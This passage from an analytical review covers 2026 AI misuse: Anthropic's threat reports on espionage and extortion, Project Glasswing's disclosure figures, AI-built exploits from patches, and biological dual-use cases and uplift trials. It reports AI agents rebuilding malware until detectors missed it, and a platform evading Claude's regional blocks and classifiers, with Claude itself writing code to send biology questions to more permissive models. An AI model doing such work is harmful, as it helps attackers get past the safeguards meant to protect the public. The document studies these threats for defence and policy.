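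Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance and biological cases. Anthropic found no malicious hacking that used its Mythos models.

One attacker is a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's evidence fits earlier public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, including some it had only scouted or planned to attack. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, among them ministries, embassies and defense companies.

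The group is known to have copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, stolen the development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days reverse-engineering it. It also took mail records from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

Anthropic doesn't say what percentage of the work the model did this time, but the group used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to phish to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt and modified the malware until the product no longer detected it. Humans made each targeting decision and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions for the automation.

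The extortion cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into an online software company and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It then collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, an attacker used a single stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At an airline, the criminals reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

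The operators typically gave the AI a general goal and let it work out the details, and they often didn't understand the victim's systems. They chose the targets themselves and worked to turn the stolen data into money. Anthropic does not report how much anyone paid.

Several of the most serious break-ins in the September report came from operations where a human directed every step, so more automation did not always mean more harm.

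### Does sophistication still show who is attacking?

Anthropic concludes from these cases that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. Two other cases support this. A lone, politically motivated French-speaking hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organizations, which included political parties and media outlets. A Chinese-speaking espionage team that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organizations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. An investigator who saw only the results could easily have blamed a large professional unit.

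Although Anthropic picked unusual cases, one good counterexample is enough to show that investigators cannot safely assume that only a state could run such a campaign. But unusual cases cannot show how often that assumption fails. Anthropic believes that the same campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but it has not measured this, and some lone hackers were formidable before AI.

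In the account study, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between users' technical skill and the rest of their risk score, so skill accounts for about 8 percent of its variation. The least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques and the most skilled on about 20. But the study did not test whether anyone could tell a state attacker from a criminal one.

Anthropic's own investigators still linked GTG-20006 to Russia through its language, methods and choice of targets. For the 2025 campaign, Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and a nine-to-six working day with weekends off. Investigators have lost one clue, but probably not their best one. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google's analysts made a related point in September.

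### Has AI moved costs onto defenders?

The main evidence for the second conclusion is the Russian group's self-repairing malware. Once a security company can recognize a piece of malware, it can block it for all its customers, and the attacker has to build a replacement. That used to take time and money. If AI agents build the replacement, the attacker spends very little of either, while the defender still has to find the next version.

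Anthropic says that this lets attackers outpace defenders "at least in theory". The qualification is necessary because Anthropic reports neither side's hours or spending, and its evidence comes from one group. The argument is strongest for detection that relies on recognizing known malware. An attacker who disguises a program still has to copy the mailboxes, and a defender can watch for that. Cheaper attacks do not by themselves make defense more expensive. Defenders can automate too, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the 2025 campaign.

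Companies access AI models through secret keys, and anyone who steals a key can run up charges on the owner's account. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations at the owner's expense. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges pass $100,000 in a single day and reach $1 million in the worst cases. Thieves also resell access, so some of those charges had nothing to do with hacking.

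### What one company can see

A developer's records, unlike a victim's, contain the attacker's instructions, so an investigator can see which steps a person ordered and which the model took without being told to. Anthropic can estimate the division of labor between them only because it has these records.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools and may use different models at different stages, so Anthropic may have seen only part of some operations. Anthropic's cases also include only the attackers it caught, and careless attackers are easier to catch. One of the extortionists had left a server and several passwords exposed.

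Anthropic then chose which cases to publish. It describes the September cases as notable and novel, not typical, and it picked the 832 accounts because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques. The threat looks smaller than it is because Anthropic misses the best-hidden attackers, but larger because it selects the most striking cases, and nobody outside the company can work out which effect is stronger. Martin observed that Anthropic had published no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether hacking with Claude is becoming more common or Anthropic is finding more of it.

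The evidence also can't measure uplift without a comparison group, and nobody observed the same attackers working without AI. Klein's team of ten is an estimate of that missing comparison. A real one is getting harder to make. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that it was safe to assume every attacker now uses AI in some capacity.

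These reports are progress on the agenda's question about *observing dual use*, but they describe individual cases and don't show how common such cases are. The reports have improved, and the September one included the technical indicators whose absence Beaumont had noted in 2025. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned that companies will stop publishing such findings unless someone rewards or requires it.

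### Google's record for 2026

Google's threat analysts offer a partial check, because they also draw on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and on servers that attackers left exposed. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a spring case in which an attacker used an AI coding tool to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. But Google's analysts wrote in September that they had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

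Two months later, on November 16, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that turned newly released patches into exploits and launched them with no human involved. Google found the system on an exposed server, next to data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that the data was stolen with the system's exploits.

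Google called this a first, a year after Anthropic announced an attack "without substantial human intervention". The two claims are compatible, because GTG-1002 still needed a person to approve each escalation. But Anthropic's September report describes one criminal group whose agents attacked websites unsupervised, so the first case Google saw may not have been the first to happen.

Anthropic, Google and the FBI agree that these methods are spreading. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using a freely available AI hacking framework since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. But Google found that such frameworks give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, the reverse of what Anthropic saw in the Russian group. Most attackers apparently could not yet do what that group did, though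 Google expects their tools to become stealthier.

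## Repairing software faster: Project Glasswing and what followed

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's effort to repair important software before attackers have models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. It is the best available test of the agenda's question on *faster defense*, because Anthropic publishes how many flaws it has reported in open-source software and how many the maintainers have fixed. By November 2, 2026, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws. The important question for the agenda is whether that gap is structural or whether money, automation and quicker updates can close it.

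### Who got the model and what they found

Anthropic launched the project on April 7 by giving Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations whose software many others depend on. The group included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organizations and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, according to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

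On May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

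Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it counts repairs. The total of 10,000 counts only discoveries, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic withholds the details until users have had time to update. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move", objected to the secrecy, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His denial has some support, since the model's clearest lead in testing was in building exploits, and Anthropic itself says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

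Anthropic partly addresses the complaint about secrecy with a public ledger of its findings in open-source software. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), the company first publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the description since. The ledger doesn't cover what the partners found in their own software.

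Fortune (2026) raised a different objection, that a single company was deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever developed. Anthropic responded to the demand by admitting more organizations, but it still chose which ones. About 150 organizations in more than 15 countries joined after the launch, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. In August it added a newer model, Mythos 5, to Claude Security, its product for companies to scan their own code (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On October 6 it moved Glasswing's members into a larger program with three levels of access for vetted security professionals.

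### From a suspected flaw to a repair

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change, and most other software builds on it. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes counts for each stage of the repair process.

Claude first lists a candidate flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it and rates its severity. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for the project's maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after the code. The maintainers write and release a patch, which everyone who uses the software then has to install. Anthropic counts every stage except installation.

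The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from Coopersmith's (2026) post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which copied that month's totals from the dashboard. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
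| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 3,500 and the number of patches grew by 532, or six to seven new reports for every new patch.

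Most candidates are never reported. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and confirmed 94 percent of those as real. They counted a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers will probably choose not to fix it. Claude is less reliable at judging severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for only 62 percent.

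Reporting confirmed flaws is also a bottleneck on Anthropic's side. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after their review. Some of the confirmed flaws are duplicates that don't need reporting, but Anthropic says many others are waiting because of limited capacity. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without outside review.

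In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those patches. Maintainers were also already overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, because their 90 days ran out in August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, they would cover only 39 percent of them. Unannounced fixes and duplicates in the May count could raise the true share, but not by much unless they were very common.

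In the simple model used earlier, attackers and defenders each find a share *x* of 100 flaws. Defenders lost their late advantage even when they fixed half of what they found, and attackers held 49.5 usable flaws at *x* = 0.9. At a repair rate as low as 12 percent, better models help defenders very little. Attackers hold 9.9 usable flaws when *x* is 0.1, 47 at 0.5 and 80 at 0.9, compared with 10, 50 and 90 if defenders fixed nothing.

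Companies repair their own code much faster, so the twelve percent figure is too pessimistic for software as a whole. Customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says this is because these companies fix code they own, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. This is evidence against a purely technical explanation of the gap, because repair can keep up much better when whoever finds a flaw can also change the code and has paid staff to do it.

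### What the maintainers say

Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they would have time to design patches. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from others. UA.News' *Anthropic launches free AI scanner for open-source projects* names Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and Google among those who have had to cope with them.

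Even an accurate report creates work for a maintainer. According to VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's ledger, the maintainer still has to determine whether the bug affects security, whether an attacker can reach the code, whether someone else has already found the bug, and whether it falls within what the project promised to protect. Maintainers know the answers better than any outside reviewer, which limits how much of this work Anthropic can take over.

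Other maintainers welcome the reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can run it to confirm immediately that the flaw is real. But OpenSSL has a company behind it, and two people running a project in their spare time may find the same reports much harder to handle.

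Slowing down is also risky. VulnCheck expects other researchers with AI tools to discover many of the same flaws while Anthropic's findings wait, and it worries that attackers will too. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

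The same policy commits Anthropic to a pace that maintainers can sustain, and it will be hard to keep both promises. A deadline can make a flaw a higher priority, but it doesn't add maintainers to fix it. Well-staffed projects will probably patch sooner. For a neglected project, the main effect may be that an unpatched flaw becomes public two months earlier. That would at least let users disable the affected software or protect it in other ways.

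### Attackers can learn from the patch

A patch protects only the machines that install it, and attackers can use it against the rest by comparing the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was. This used to take scarce experts weeks, which gave everyone else time to update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that time is left when a model does the work, in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*.

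In one test, Mythos Preview received 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It triggered the underlying flaw in 14 cases and built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and for these patches the median wait was 19 days. An attacker who watched the source code could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before users could install the fix.

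Windows is a harder target because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos Preview still built eight exploits from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The exploits gave an ordinary account full control of the machine, and cost about $2,000 each on average. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 patched flaws "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited, but the model could crash Windows through 13 of those 14. Organizations that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait should now be less confident in them.

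These tests leave out much of a real attack, including finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The Firefox test also used the standalone JavaScript engine instead of the full browser. But writing the exploit was the step that depended most on rare skills, and the researchers suggest replacing the term "N-day" with "N-hour" for that step.

Once a patch is released, a machine is vulnerable from the time an exploit exists until someone installs the patch. If the exploit takes 8 hours, as it did for the small open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash, an organization that takes 30 days to patch is vulnerable for 29.7 days, and one that takes 7 days is vulnerable for 6.7. The table compares this with two older cases that Xiao and colleagues cite. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch, and in 2023 a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in networking equipment,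 took about two weeks.

| Time until the exploit or attack | Days vulnerable if patched in 30 days | Days vulnerable if patched in 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 59 days (WannaCry) | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days (Citrix Bleed) | 16 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 29.7 | 6.7 |

Weekly patching would have been fast enough for both of the older cases, but it isn't fast enough for an exploit that takes hours. It still removes more than three quarters of the exposure that monthly patching leaves. Attackers have little left to gain from speed, since cutting the exploit time from 8 hours to 4 would add only 4 hours of exposure. Defenders can still remove a full day of exposure by patching a day sooner. Mozilla has already moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

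Even large companies with good tools install patches more slowly than models can analyze them. Xiao and colleagues note that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organization's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes a flaw's full technical details, to give users time to update. That delay protects users less than it once did if a model can work out the flaw from the patch in an afternoon.

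Weaker evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* cites an analysis of 69,159 flaws by the company Cogent Security, in which the average time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 125.3 days in January 2025 to half a day in April 2026. If Cogent grouped the flaws by disclosure date, the analysis overstates the fall, because slower exploits for flaws disclosed in April 2026 had not yet had time to appear. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase. The system Google discovered in November, which turned new patches into exploits without human involvement, is an early sign that this prediction was right.

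### Free scans without human review

On October 8, six months after launching Glasswing, Anthropic acknowledged in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It responded with the Cyber Mission, a long-term program that begins with open-source software and critical infrastructure.

For open-source software, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans a project and emails the results to its maintainers. Each report explains the suspected flaw, shows how to reproduce it and, where possible, proposes a fix. Nobody at Anthropic or the outside firms checks the reports first, which avoids the delay of human review but leaves the checking to maintainers. In return, unreviewed reports carry no publication deadline, and a project can pause them at any time. Infobae, citing a count by The Hacker News,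 reports that 116 applications to join had come in by the time of the announcement.

Anthropic had penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, assess 97 supposedly serious findings from an early version. Help Net Security reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. If that rate holds in regular use, maintainers will spend little time on invalid findings.

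Duplicates may be the bigger problem. According to Infobae, Anthropic had sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports by early October, but the dashboard for November 2 lists only 3,225. Anthropic says the total fell because many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and because it withdrew some. The two figures may not cover exactly the same thing, but the drop suggests that maintainers had received well over a thousand reports they didn't need.

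Anthropic intends the scanner for teams that already keep up with the serious flaws reported to them and have time for more. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves out the projects that are furthest behind, which need people, money, or patches they can accept with little work. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, and it supports Alpha-Omega, which helps maintainers sort through bug reports. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, Google has connected CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches, to OSS-Fuzz, its long-running service for finding bugs in open-source code. Maintainers still have to check that each patch removes the flaw and doesn't break anything else.

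### Proving that a program cannot crash

Scanning and patching deal with flaws one at a time, while formal verification tries to rule out a whole class of them by proving mathematically that a program always behaves as a written specification requires. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the verification company Galois argues that AI can now write the proofs, the slowest and most expensive part of the process. Galois has an interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic soon provided a large example of this.

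Working with Theorem, a verification company, Anthropic had Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Many libraries already come with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Claude turned these tests into precise specifications and then proved, for 239 points where data enters the libraries, that the code would not crash under stated conditions. When it found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof.

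A proof covers every input the specification allows, while a fuzz test can try only some of them. Claude found defects that ordinary testing had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Another was a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a third was a counting error that could make a decompression program write outside its assigned memory.

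A separate program called Rocq checks each proof, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that this suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again, so it doesn't matter how many bad arguments the model makes up. The checker is also small enough for people to verify thoroughly.

People still have to trust the specification. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first define how a program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything users will do with it. Anthropic's proofs mostly concern crashes, and many serious flaws never cause one. For example, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. Software that accepts a forged certificate can keep running, so a proof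 that it never crashes would not reveal the flaw.

The proofs also cover only programs that do one task at a time, are compiled for RISC-V processors, and run in a simplified model of Linux. Because the proofs are about the compiled machine code, they don't automatically carry over to versions for other processors, which most servers and phones use. Even so, proofs are a more lasting defense than another round of scanning, because even a better model can't find a crash that a valid proof has ruled out. Xiao and colleagues recommend a related approach, rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust that prevent many memory errors.

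### Systems that are hard to patch

Repairs are hardest to speed up in power grids and water systems. Operators can't simply switch these systems off to install an update, so known flaws go unfixed for years, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source* explains. Finding more flaws does little good if operators can't fix the ones they already know about.

In January 2026, before Glasswing, Anthropic described experiments with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, on using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic presented the work as a response to attackers' growing use of AI and as an example of what companies and government laboratories can do together. Success in finding weaknesses would not solve the problem of installing repairs in a running plant.

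The Cyber Mission's infrastructure program goes further by working through the contractors that already maintain these systems. It gives them Anthropic's models, on-site engineers and research on current threats. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists 11 founding partners, including Hitachi, Rockwell Automation and Dragos. Working through contractors is sensible because one that looks after many plants can use what it learns at one plant to help the others. But Sabin found it unclear how the partners would test and install fixes without interrupting service, and who would pay for the computing. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of such infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

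The gap between attack and repair looks structural for old industrial equipment, because finding flaws and writing patches faster doesn't help an operator who can't interrupt service to install the patches. It looks much less structural for a browser that updates itself every week or a company that can repair its own code. Open-source projects are in between. Their delays come mostly from a shortage of people, which funding and reliable automatic patches could reduce, although by November neither had stopped the backlog from growing.

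Operators who can't patch quickly have to limit the damage a break-in can do. In its May update, Anthropic recommended stricter default network settings, two-factor authentication, and thorough logs to help defenders notice intruders. This is all old advice, and it works against undiscovered flaws as well as known ones that have gone unpatched for years.

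## Biological research that could serve weapons: five cases from 2026

Evidence on the *offense-defense balance* in biology comes mostly from AI companies' records of what scientists asked for, and from trials in which people attempted biological tasks with and without a model. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described five cases from its records. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before.

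The people involved were working scientists, and every case involved getting around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Research | What Claude contributed | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Nothing to the grant application; later, editing of research write-ups | Blocked the application |
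| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing, by older models | Kept the work off stronger models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defenses | A complete grant application in about an hour | Let it through |
| Venom toxins as a source of painkillers and other drugs | A catalog of toxins and software to optimize them | Mostly let it through |
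| Redesigned toxins for a national research program | Computational research and progress reports | Mostly let it through |

### The chikungunya application

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, although the classifier had blocked every exchange.

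The request had come through a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through American servers to get around Anthropic's regional blocks, and used a service that keeps no record of what users write. The platform's developer had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

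Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developer was using consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for that change, because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

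The classifier worked as Anthropic intended, since Claude did not help with the application. But the applicant had access to another model, and Anthropic does not report whether that model wrote it.

### The bird-flu researcher

The second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about highly pathogenic bird flu, including how it adapts to mammals and causes disease beyond the lungs. The virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, and almost nobody is immune, but it does not yet pass efficiently from person to person. A variant that did could start a pandemic. The research was at an early stage, though labels in the data suggested that the group already had virus samples.

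Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which were among its weakest. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical, and said it included help with data analysis, study ideas and study design. Helping to design a study is more than clerical work, but it is plausible that the uplift was limited, because neither model could do biology at an expert's level.

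### Why intent is hard to read

Scientists who know which changes help bird flu infect mammals can watch for them in wild birds, but someone else could use the same knowledge to try to create them. The pox application proposed to weaken a virus by removing a gene that disables immune defenses. Knowing what the gene does is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen that effect. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines.

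Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and asking them might not settle the matter. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Some of the warning signs are weaker than they look. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including vaccine research. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rule on location, so the bans do not show that it judged the research illegitimate. The involvement of a military institute is a better reason for concern, but armies also develop vaccines. The most suspicious detail is that the researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in official progress reports.

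Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that a classifier that reads requests cannot both permit the benefits and prevent the harm, and that companies should offer the most advanced biological help only to users they have verified. Someone then has to decide who qualifies, and in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the computer scientist John Thickstun objected that AI companies are making such value judgments for society without democratic oversight.

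### Trials with and without AI

The cases show that scientists at state institutions want to use Claude, but not how much difference it makes. Controlled trials measure this directly, though most have tested novices.

The largest study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in the summer of 2025 in a Cambridge, Massachusetts, laboratory run by the nonprofit Active Site. The 153 participants, who had minimal laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6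 percent).

No single task showed a statistically significant difference either, although the AI group did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

This null result is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect for these novices and these models, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

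The reasons the models didn't help more matter for predicting what newer ones will do. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in physical skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND later examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models can correct that advice even if users' physical skills don't improve.

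The effect is much larger on computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it, and 47 with technical training worked in only one condition. Answers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. The researchers had scores from experts with only internet access for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat those experts on three.

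The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI averaged 28 percent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent by themselves. Novices were evidently getting only part of the help the models could give, so that help could grow as people learn to use the models, even if the models stayed the same.

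Britain's AISI also found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, as reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Other laboratory studies have been too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. One was a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which the trend favored the AI group. The other was an Anthropic study of eight people, which found no evidence of uplift.

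One of the newest trials, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with the company's new model, Beam, than with the open-weight model Kimi K3. That comparison helps a company decide whether releasing its model would add to the existing danger. It doesn't measure the uplift from AI as a whole, because every participant had a model. Reflection cautions that the study was small, its results were not statistically significant, and it involved no laboratory work.

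Trained biologists are more like the people in Anthropic's cases than novices are. Anthropic ran two planning trials for Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with PhDs did significantly better with AI than with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully viable. As with the novices, this is evidence about planning, not about what they could have done in a laboratory.

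Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be worth the cost. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a repeat found a fivefold uplift.

### Why Anthropic no longer rules out meaningful help

Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can't say the same of current models, which can help with many complex scientific tasks.

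Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached only the lower threshold. It called its judgment about the higher one much less clear than for earlier models, and it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also treats the next version, Mythos 5.1, as having reached only the lower threshold, again with some uncertainty.

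The evidence behind these judgments is thin. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique, the human evaluations of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. So few people could easily miss a real danger, but they could also overrate a model that writes convincingly about biology. Anthropic accurately describes its stronger safeguards as a precaution, since it has not shown that a current model would let anyone make a weapon they could not have made before.

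### What the classifiers cost researchers

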